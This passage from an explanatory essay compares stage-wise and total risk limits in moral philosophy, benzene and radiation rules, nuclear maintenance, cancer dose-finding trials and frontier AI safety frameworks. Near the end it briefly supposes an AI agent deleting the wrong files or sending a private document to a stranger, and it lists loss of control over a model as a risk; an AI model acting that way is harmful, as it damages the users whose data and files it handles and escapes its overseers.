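The threshold rules out shooting the one man but allows the soldier to destroy a city. Limiting average harm per person at each stage has the same fault, because on average 10% of the people exposed die in the second and third cases, and 10.1% in the first. A limit on the expected number of deaths ranks the tactics correctly. The choice between these limits is unimportant if a clinic treats the same number of patients whatever it decides, but a regulator comparing a project that endangers ten people with one that endangers ten million needs to consider the expected number of deaths as well as the average harm.

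### A threshold for the whole sequence

Hawley (2008), in *Moral absolutism defended*, keeps a single threshold and applies it to combinations of acts. As Lee-Stronach explains the rule, one first eliminates every option whose chance of breaking a prohibition is above the threshold, then chooses the best of the rest. Shooting both skiers has a 7.84% chance of breaking a prohibition, which is above the threshold, so the marksman may shoot only one.

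Huemer objects that a limit on the risk of a whole sequence would require abolishing criminal courts. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. After a little over 1,000 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person exceeds 5%, and a large country has many more trials than that.

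Lee-Stronach gives a medical version with 30 patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one person, so it is ruled out even if the threshold for that chance is as high as 95%. The same threshold rules out giving everyone drug B, and a separate rule against using the more dangerous drug rules out any mixture. No option is left, although drug A is clearly best for each patient.

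Neither objection works against a limit on average harm. The chance of harming at least one person approaches 100% as the number of people grows, even if the risk to each is small, but the average harm per person doesn't grow with the number of people. If everyone gets drug A, three of the 30 patients suffer harm on average, so a limit of 10% would permit it. This is a good reason to state limits for large populations as averages or expected numbers rather than as a chance that anyone suffers harm.

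Huemer also asks whose earlier risks should count toward the threshold. If everyone's risks count, a risk that a stranger took yesterday could make an act wrong today. If only a person's own risks count, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next trial, while another juror needs only 95%. Any limit on the total raises this question. An institution such as a health service can reasonably answer it by keeping one total for all its doctors, but there is no reasonable answer for doctors who each keep their own. Stage limits avoid part of the problem because harm in one period doesn't reduce the allowance for the next, though someone still has to decide whose harm counts within a period.

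### Weighing the risk

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities without a probability threshold. They argue that ordinary expected utility theory can handle, under risk, the view that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how, using an example about killing. In the example, the value of saving lives approaches a maximum of 100 as more lives are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. It is then never right to kill someone who is certainly innocent, but saving enough lives can justify killing someone who has up to a 10% chance of being innocent.

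For the two skiers, suppose that saving one group is worth 60 and saving both is worth 85, since the value has to level off below 100. A 4% chance of killing an innocent person has a value of −40. Shooting one skier then has a net value of 60 − 40 = 20, and shooting both has a net value of 85 − 80 = 5, so the marksman should shoot only one. This doesn't break Huemer's principle, because the second shot is now right only if the marksman doesn't take the first.

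On this view, the second group's lives count for less only because the first group is safe, which is hard to accept. The answer also depends on how one divides up the decision. A marksman who considered each skier separately would shoot both. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the defence needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or sequences, so the problem of defining a stage remains.

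Huemer prefers to give every wrong a finite weight and multiply it by its probability, with no maximum on the good that can outweigh it. If each group is worth 60, each shot has a net value of 20 and the pair 40, however the acts are divided. For treatment decisions, the equivalent is a score with a fixed penalty for harm. Splitting a stage in two doesn't change the total score, because the benefits and harms of the halves add up to those of the whole. However, if one such risk is acceptable by this score, so are a thousand of them. Anyone who finds that total unacceptable has to add a limit on total expected harm or raise the penalty.

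### Judging each choice separately

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney keeps the threshold but applies it only to single choices. A combination of choices is acceptable if each choice in it is. Tarsney argues that theories with strict prohibitions don't allow trade-offs between occasions. For example, they forbid a lie today even if it would prevent the same person from telling five lies later. Stage limits likewise forbid excess harm now even if it would prevent more harm later.

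Tarsney counts shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices, because the marksman can control what happens to each skier independently. This suggests another way to define a stage, by what the decision-maker can control separately rather than by time or physical movements. But if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, there is just one choice, its risk is 7.84%, and the marksman has to let 20 people die. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view, and concedes that the view may fail because it is hard to say what counts as one choice.

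The view also sets no limit on the total. Tarsney considers someone who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, and does so 1,000 times. On average ten innocent people die, and at least one almost certainly does. Forbidding the later acts would mean that someone may not take a risk that another person may take, merely because they have used up a "moral risk budget". That seems unfair when people act separately. The 1,000th group of ten also has as strong a claim to rescue as the first.

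This argument is less convincing for an organization that can decide how many choices it has. A company could divide one dangerous project into 1,000 parts that it can approve or cancel independently, and each part could pass a limit that the whole project would fail. When the decision-maker controls the number of stages, there needs to be a limit on total expected harm as well as on each stage.

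## How do regulators and trial designers set limits for each period or decision?

Several official safety rules limit both the total and how much of it can fall in a short period. These short-term limits are looser than the stage limits in the two-stage example. Reaching the short-term limit in every period would bring the sum well above the permitted total.

### Benzene at work

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Benzene* (1987) cut the permitted amount in workplace air from 10 parts per million to an average of 1 over eight hours, and set a short-term limit of 5 parts per million. eCFR's *Benzene*, the current text of the regulation, applies the short-term limit to the average over any 15 minutes, and applies both limits to each employee separately.

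An eight-hour shift contains 32 quarter-hours, so a limit of 1 part per million averaged over the shift would, by itself, let a worker breathe 32 parts per million for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the day. The 15-minute limit by itself would allow 5 parts per million all day. Together, the limits allow at most 96 minutes at 5 parts per million, and only if the air is clean for the rest of the shift.

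Dividing the eight-hour allowance equally would have set the limit at 1 part per million in every quarter-hour. That would have ruled out short tasks with higher exposure, such as opening a tank, even on days when the worker's total was low. The looser limit of 5 parts per million prevents the highest peaks and leaves employers some freedom in how exposure varies below that level.

The same design would reduce the benefit lost to stage limits in the two-stage treatment example. Suppose the total budget is still 0.12, but expected harm at either stage may reach 0.08 instead of 0.06. The best policy then gives strong treatment to three quarters of patients at stage 1 and one quarter at stage 2. Its benefit is 5.5, halfway between the 5 possible under stage limits of 0.06 and the 6 possible under the total budget alone.

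Because the regulation limits the average over "any" 15 minutes, a worker can't spend 15 minutes above the limit by straddling two periods. If the periods began at fixed times, a worker could breathe 10 parts per million for the last half of one period and the first half of the next, and none for the rest of either. Each period would average 5, although the worker had spent 15 minutes at twice the limit.

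### Why the eight-hour average was not enough

J. Donald Millar, who directed the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace hazards, argued for a short-term limit in *NIOSH Testimony on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration Proposed Rule* (1986). He said that an average of 1 part per million would not protect workers well enough without a limit on peaks. OSHA had also asked about averaging over a 40-hour week, and Millar replied that this would allow more than 150 parts per million for 15 minutes.

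The evidence that peaks do extra harm is mixed. In one study that Millar cites, chemical workers with intermittent peaks below 25 parts per million died of cancers of the blood and lymph system at about 3.4 times the expected rate. A 15-minute peak of 25 parts per million averages less than 0.8 over eight hours, so the eight-hour limit alone would allow it. But the study also found that risk rose with cumulative exposure, so the peaks may have mattered only because they added to the total.

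Millar also cites an experiment in which a single six-hour exposure to 3 parts per million caused genetic changes in rats. This is weak support for a 15-minute limit, since six hours at 3 parts per million averages 2.25 over eight hours and would exceed the eight-hour limit anyway.

Other evidence in the testimony favours a limit on the total. Part of the benzene in the body has a half-life of about 24 hours, so some of what a worker absorbs on Monday is still there on Tuesday. In a study of rubber workers, cumulative dose predicted leukaemia deaths better than any other measure the researchers tried. The researchers used a model to estimate that 40 years of exposure to an average of 1 part per million raises the odds of dying from leukaemia to 1.7 times the normal odds. The estimate was 14.8 times for 5 parts per million and 221 times for 10, though the last figure is extremely uncertain,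 with a confidence interval from 4.8 to 9,897.

If the model is roughly right, harm depends on each person's total exposure over a career, so spreading a given amount over more people would help but spreading it over more days would not. This supports a limit for each employee instead of an average across the workforce. The regulation's exposure limits apply to each employee per shift, but none covers a whole career.

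### An exposure limit can permit a lot of expected harm

Limiting benzene to 1 part per million does not hold the chance of leukaemia at any particular level. Millar quotes OSHA's estimate that exposure at this limit would cause 5 to 16 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Reducing that to one extra death per 1,000 would require an average exposure between 0.0625 and 0.2 parts per million. Millar recommended 0.1 parts per million, with a 15-minute limit of 1 part per million.

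OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million based on what industry could achieve, according to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), which puts the predicted deaths at 10 per 1,000. An employer can therefore comply and still cause more expected harm than OSHA would accept if that harm were easier to prevent.

An exposure limit for air can also leave out what workers absorb through their skin. Millar describes an estimate that a worker building 150 tyres a day could absorb about 6 milligrams of benzene this way, compared with 14 milligrams from breathing air at the limit for eight hours.

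A limit on cases of leukaemia during a shift would be useless, because leukaemia may take years to develop and can have causes other than benzene. Inspectors can measure benzene in the air the same day, so limiting exposure is a practical way to count later harm against the day that contributed to it.

### Radiation doses over one year and five

Radiation protection sets limits over longer periods. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average limit for workers of 20 millisieverts a year over a defined five-year period, with no single year above 50, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its likely effect on health. Without the annual limit, a worker could receive the whole five-year total of 100 millisieverts in one year.

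According to the Health Physics Society, the commission judged a lifetime dose of about 1,000 millisieverts tolerable and spread it over a 50-year career, which gives 20 millisieverts a year. It allowed up to 50 in one year for flexibility. The higher figure is partly a concession to employers, since a flat limit of 20 every year would be stricter.

Because the five-year periods are defined in advance, a worker can receive high doses at the end of one period and the start of the next. For example, a worker could receive 50 millisieverts in each of the last two years of one period and each of the first two years of the next. Each period would total 100, but the worker would have received 200 in four years. A limit on the total dose in any five consecutive years would prevent this, just as the benzene rule limits exposure in any 15-minute period.

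These limits on whole-body dose mainly address cancer. ICRPaedia lists separate limits for the skin, hands and feet, to prevent direct damage to tissue. Spreading the dose over time helps prevent tissue damage, because the damage appears only above a threshold and the body can repair some of it between exposures. But regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the total dose, however the dose is spread.

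Radiation dose limits do not apply to patients because, according to ICRPaedia, they could make diagnosis or treatment less effective and do more harm than good. Doctors have to justify each procedure instead. This is a reason to be cautious about applying industrial safety limits to medicine, where the person who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit.

### A proposal to carry unused doses forward

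US regulations limit workers to a radiation dose of 5 rem, or 50 millisieverts, each year, with no five-year average, according to eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults*. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting workers use allowance left over from earlier years. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, provided the total for that year and the preceding four stayed within 25 rem.

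Suppose a worker has received 3 rem in each of the past four years. That leaves 13 of the 25 rem allowed over five years, but the annual ceiling restricts this year's dose to 10. If the worker receives all 10, the total for the latest four years is 19 rem, which leaves 6 for the following year. A worker with no recent exposure could receive 10, 10 and 5 rem in three years, compared with a total of 15 under the ordinary limit.

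This resembles the driving software that carried its unused budget forward, except that here a fixed ceiling limits the total for the last period, however much went unused earlier. The ceiling is still high by international standards. A dose of 10 rem in one year would be double the commission's annual maximum and equal to its entire five-year allowance.

The NRC defends the change by describing annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals". This is correct for cancer under the usual model, in which risk is proportional to dose. The NRC cites a fatal cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, so 10 rem adds a risk of 1 in 200 whether the worker receives it in one year or two. AIP reports that the agency keeps this model in the proposal, although it has doubts about the model at very low doses. The NRC excludes the lens of the eye from the extension because the risk there is more uncertain.

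Employers now sometimes bring in extra workers so that nobody exceeds the annual limit. If a job involves a total dose of 10 rem, two workers can receive 5 rem each. The expected number of cancers is 0.005 whether one worker does the job or two, but with two, neither bears the whole risk. The NRC objects that this practice can add cost and time out of proportion to the danger. Its calculation is correct for the total risk, but someone who cares how much risk one person bears could still prefer two workers.

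US regulations already have a procedure for exceeding the annual limit in exceptional cases, with a lifetime ceiling and extra paperwork. The NRC has received no reports of its use since it took effect after a 1991 revision. ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul* reports that the NRC expects the new extension to be used sparingly, for work such as refuelling, and that the rule could take effect in early 2027 if the agency adopts it.

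### A price for doses below the limit

A limit by itself gives employers no reason to reduce harm further once they meet it. Radiation rules have dealt with this by requiring employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to replace ALARA with fixed thresholds for action and a comparison of costs and benefits.

Under planned guidance, an employer could decline a protective measure that costs more than $5,200 for each rem it cuts from the total dose to everyone exposed. At the cancer risk quoted above, that is about $10 million for each death avoided. The regulator openly sets a price on risk and also sets a limit for each person, the same combination of a score and a limit that reduced both benefit and harm in the treatment example.

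The price makes decisions more predictable, but its effect depends on the estimate of cancer risk. If the true risk per rem were twice as high, employers using $5,200 would reject some measures that were worth taking, though the annual limit would still apply.

### Maintenance at nuclear power plants

Maintenance can make a nuclear plant temporarily more dangerous, because equipment that would help in an accident is out of service. US plants have to assess this danger before they start work. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) describes one way to do it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the guideline, with clarifications, in *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018).

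The guideline uses both a rate and an accumulated probability. The rate is the core damage frequency, the number of times a year that serious damage to the reactor core would happen if the plant stayed as it is during the work. To find the accumulated probability, one subtracts the plant's ordinary rate and multiplies by the duration:

$$\text{added probability} = (\text{rate during the work} - \text{ordinary rate}) \times \text{time}$$

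If the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, managers should think carefully before starting, keep the work very short and know exactly which events cause the danger. If the added probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, they should act to manage the risk. If it is above 1 in 100,000, they should not normally choose to start. For a large early release of radioactive material, these probability thresholds are ten times lower.

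Suppose a plant's ordinary rate is 1 in 100,000 a year. The two measures can then disagree:

| Rate during the work, per year | Duration | Added probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 minutes | 0.6 in a million | Rate too high for routine work, although little risk accumulates |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 days | 6.7 in a million | Steps to manage the risk |
| 1 in 5,000 | 30 days | 15.6 in a million | Rate acceptable, but accumulated risk too high |

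The half-hour job has the lowest added probability of the three. If the estimates were exact, there would be little reason to worry about it more than the others. But a rate of 1 in 100 a year suggests that few backups remain, so an error in the model or an overrun could matter a great deal. If the job took ten hours, the added probability would rise to 11 in a million. The advice to understand exactly what causes the danger fits this reasoning, although the guideline does not state the reasoning explicitly.

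### When does the running total start again?

The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline applies its probability bands to one planned arrangement of equipment at a time, so a plant could keep each job within the lowest band and still accumulate a large risk. If each week's work added a risk of 0.9 in a million, no job would require special steps, but the total for a year would be 47 in a million, almost five times the ordinary annual risk in the example. The guideline calls for plants that often reach the action levels to consider the combined effect on their average risk, but it does not set a fixed annual limit.

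By July 2026, most US utilities were changing to thresholds for accumulated risk, according to *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026). In an earlier survey by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the momentary rate of risk was the most common measure at 40 plant sites, although many also tracked accumulated risk.

One reason is that many plants had defined their momentary thresholds as multiples of their ordinary risk. Suppose the highest threshold is 20 times the ordinary rate, and a job raises the rate to 15 times. If safety improvements then halve the ordinary rate, the same job reaches 30 times the new ordinary rate and crosses the threshold, even though it is no more dangerous than before. A fixed limit on added probability does not penalize improvement in this way.

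Accumulated thresholds need a rule for when to reset the total to zero. Weglian suggests resetting it every week, or when risk returns close to its ordinary level. A weekly reset makes each week a stage with its own allowance, so small risks can again add up over a year.

Some US plants can also use accumulated risk to decide how long equipment may stay out of service. They must act to manage the risk when the added probability reaches 1 in a million, and restore the equipment before it reaches 1 in 100,000. Weglian notes that they must also restore it within 30 days, whatever the calculation allows. This limit is reached first for any job that adds less than about 1.2 in 10,000 to the annual rate. It protects against a model that wrongly estimates almost no risk.

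### The next patient in a cancer trial

Early-phase cancer trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed a method called escalation with overdose control, which sets a limit for each new patient. The trial's designers first choose how often severe side effects are acceptable, for example in a third of patients. The maximum tolerated dose, $M$, is the dose at which severe side effects would occur that often. Nobody knows $M$ at the start, so a statistical model estimates it from the results of the patients treated so far.

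The next patient receives the highest dose $x$ for which

$$P(M < x \mid \text{results so far}) \le \alpha$$

The predicted chance that the dose is too high must not exceed $\alpha$, which is often 25%. Suppose the results so far imply a 10% chance that $M$ is below 100 milligrams, a 25% chance that it is below 150 and a 50% chance that it is below 200. The next patient gets 150 milligrams. A method that used the median estimate of $M$ would give 200 milligrams, with a 50% chance of an overdose.

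This limits the chance of choosing too high a dose, which is different from the chance of harm. In this example, a patient who receives exactly the maximum tolerated dose still has a one in three chance of severe side effects, while a patient who receives an overdose may have no side effects.

Like a history-specific limit, this one applies after every possible set of earlier results, so it also controls the average. With 30 patients and a limit of 25%, the expected number of overdoses is at most 7.5, provided the model and its starting assumptions are right.

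The same rule follows from minimizing an expected penalty. Suppose the penalty for a dose that is too high by a given amount is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. The dose with the lowest expected penalty is then the one whose probability of being too high is exactly $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 25%, overdosing counts three times as heavily as underdosing. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore also involves judging how bad it is to give a seriously ill patient too little of a drug that might help. Some later versions raise $\alpha$ as evidence accumulates.

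Separate limits work well in dose-finding trials because many severe side effects appear within weeks, doctors can usually connect them to the drug, and each result improves the estimate for the next patient. The main exception is toxicity that appears only after repeated treatment.

### What the limits measure

| Practice | Limit for a short period or one decision | Limit for a longer period | What it limits |
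|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 5 parts per million over any 15 minutes | 1 part per million over 8 hours | Measured exposure |
| Radiation, international | 50 millisieverts in a year | 100 millisieverts in five years | Measured or calculated dose |
| Nuclear maintenance | Caution above a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 added by one arrangement of equipment | Predicted chance of core damage |
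| Dose-finding trial | 25% chance of overdose for the next patient | None in the basic rule | Predicted chance of too high a dose |

Only the maintenance guideline is stated directly in terms of the probability of the harmful event. The radiation limits apply to dose, but the proportional model converts a dose into a probability of cancer. The benzene limits do not correspond to a level of risk that anyone chose as acceptable.

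The benzene, radiation and trial limits protect each person, and the maintenance thresholds apply to each arrangement of the plant, so none of the four is a stage limit like those of Liu and colleagues. All four support the general idea of controlling risk over short periods, but they are not precedents for letting one patient's low risk offset another's high risk.

### Capability tests for advanced AI

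Rules for advanced AI mostly require a judgement about each model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs must identify a model's large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model, and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead.

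For this decision, the company normally defines risk tiers by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company may also use estimates of risk. It has to leave a safety margin for errors and for changes after the assessment. It judges each risk separately and then the model's overall risk. If the result is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

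The code lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the company must justify its choice. Companies can express probability and severity in words or numbers, and the code doesn't set a numerical limit. The overall judgement covers the risks from one model. This step doesn't add up the risks from all of a company's models, or from all companies.

Company frameworks have used similar tests. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it also requires them during development. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind also uses capability levels to decide when stronger protection is necessary.

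A capability level, like the amount of benzene in the air, describes something that could cause harm. The actual harm also depends on safeguards, who uses the model and what else those people can obtain. Capability levels are attractive mainly because testers can measure some capabilities before release. But two models at the same level could have very different expected harm if one has ten users and the other a hundred million.

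### Numbers for severity, but not for frequency

Some AI rules quantify harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

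These figures determine which events count, but not how likely such an event may be. A limit on expected harm would need both a severity threshold and a maximum probability, for example a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. The California definition also leaves out harm spread over many smaller incidents, such as a thousand accidents that kill ten people each.

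The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would require developers to put each advanced system through a federal testing programme before deployment. It would not set a numerical limit on expected harm.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies use risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but in their view current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. They think regulators should eventually define the acceptable level of risk, and that risk thresholds could play a more direct role in decisions if the estimates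 improve.

This is a sensible division of labour, but someone has to write down how the capability threshold follows from the acceptable risk. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the threshold is strict or lenient. OSHA published an estimate of deaths at its limit of 1 part per million, so critics could object that the limit still allowed too many. That objection is much harder to make against a capability threshold with no estimate attached.

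### What counts as a stage for an AI company?

A release is a natural time for a decision. But models also change between releases, and a company may use a powerful model internally long before the public can, so some frameworks have based testing intervals on progress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from further training and better methods of use. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms.

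These intervals determine when a company reassesses, but they don't limit how much harm it may cause in between, and there is no total limit to divide among them.

The lack of a total matters when many releases each carry a small risk. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year, and each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.04 a year. Testing any single model would not reveal this, and every company may consider its own releases acceptable.

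Judging each model by the risk it adds to what is already available can make this worse. The tenth model with a dangerous ability may add little risk because nine others already have that ability, so every release can pass while the overall risk rises. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk. The nuclear guideline also measures added risk, but the baseline is the plant with no equipment out for maintenance, so one maintenance job does not make the next look safer.

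### Which AI harms suit separate limits?

Separate limits work best when harm appears quickly and someone can trace it to one decision and estimate its probability. Catastrophic misuse of AI meets none of these conditions well. Someone might use a model's advice months later, combine it with help from other models, or never act on it. Catastrophic misuse is also too rare for a company to estimate its frequency by counting cases. Capability tests and required safeguards are a reasonable substitute, as exposure limits are for leukaemia, but meeting these requirements does not show that expected harm is below any particular figure.

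Limits for each period work better for frequent, smaller failures. When an AI agent deletes the wrong files or sends a private document to a stranger, the company can often see the damage within hours and may be able to use logs to identify which version of the model caused it. The company could count such incidents per million tasks and set a ceiling for each week, with a lower limit on the average for the year. It could also release each new version to a small share of users first, as a dose-finding trial starts with a few patients, and expand only if the incident rate stayed low.

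A count of incidents would miss those that nobody noticed or reported, so it might be low only because monitoring was poor. A ceiling on the rate would also let total harm grow with the number of users.
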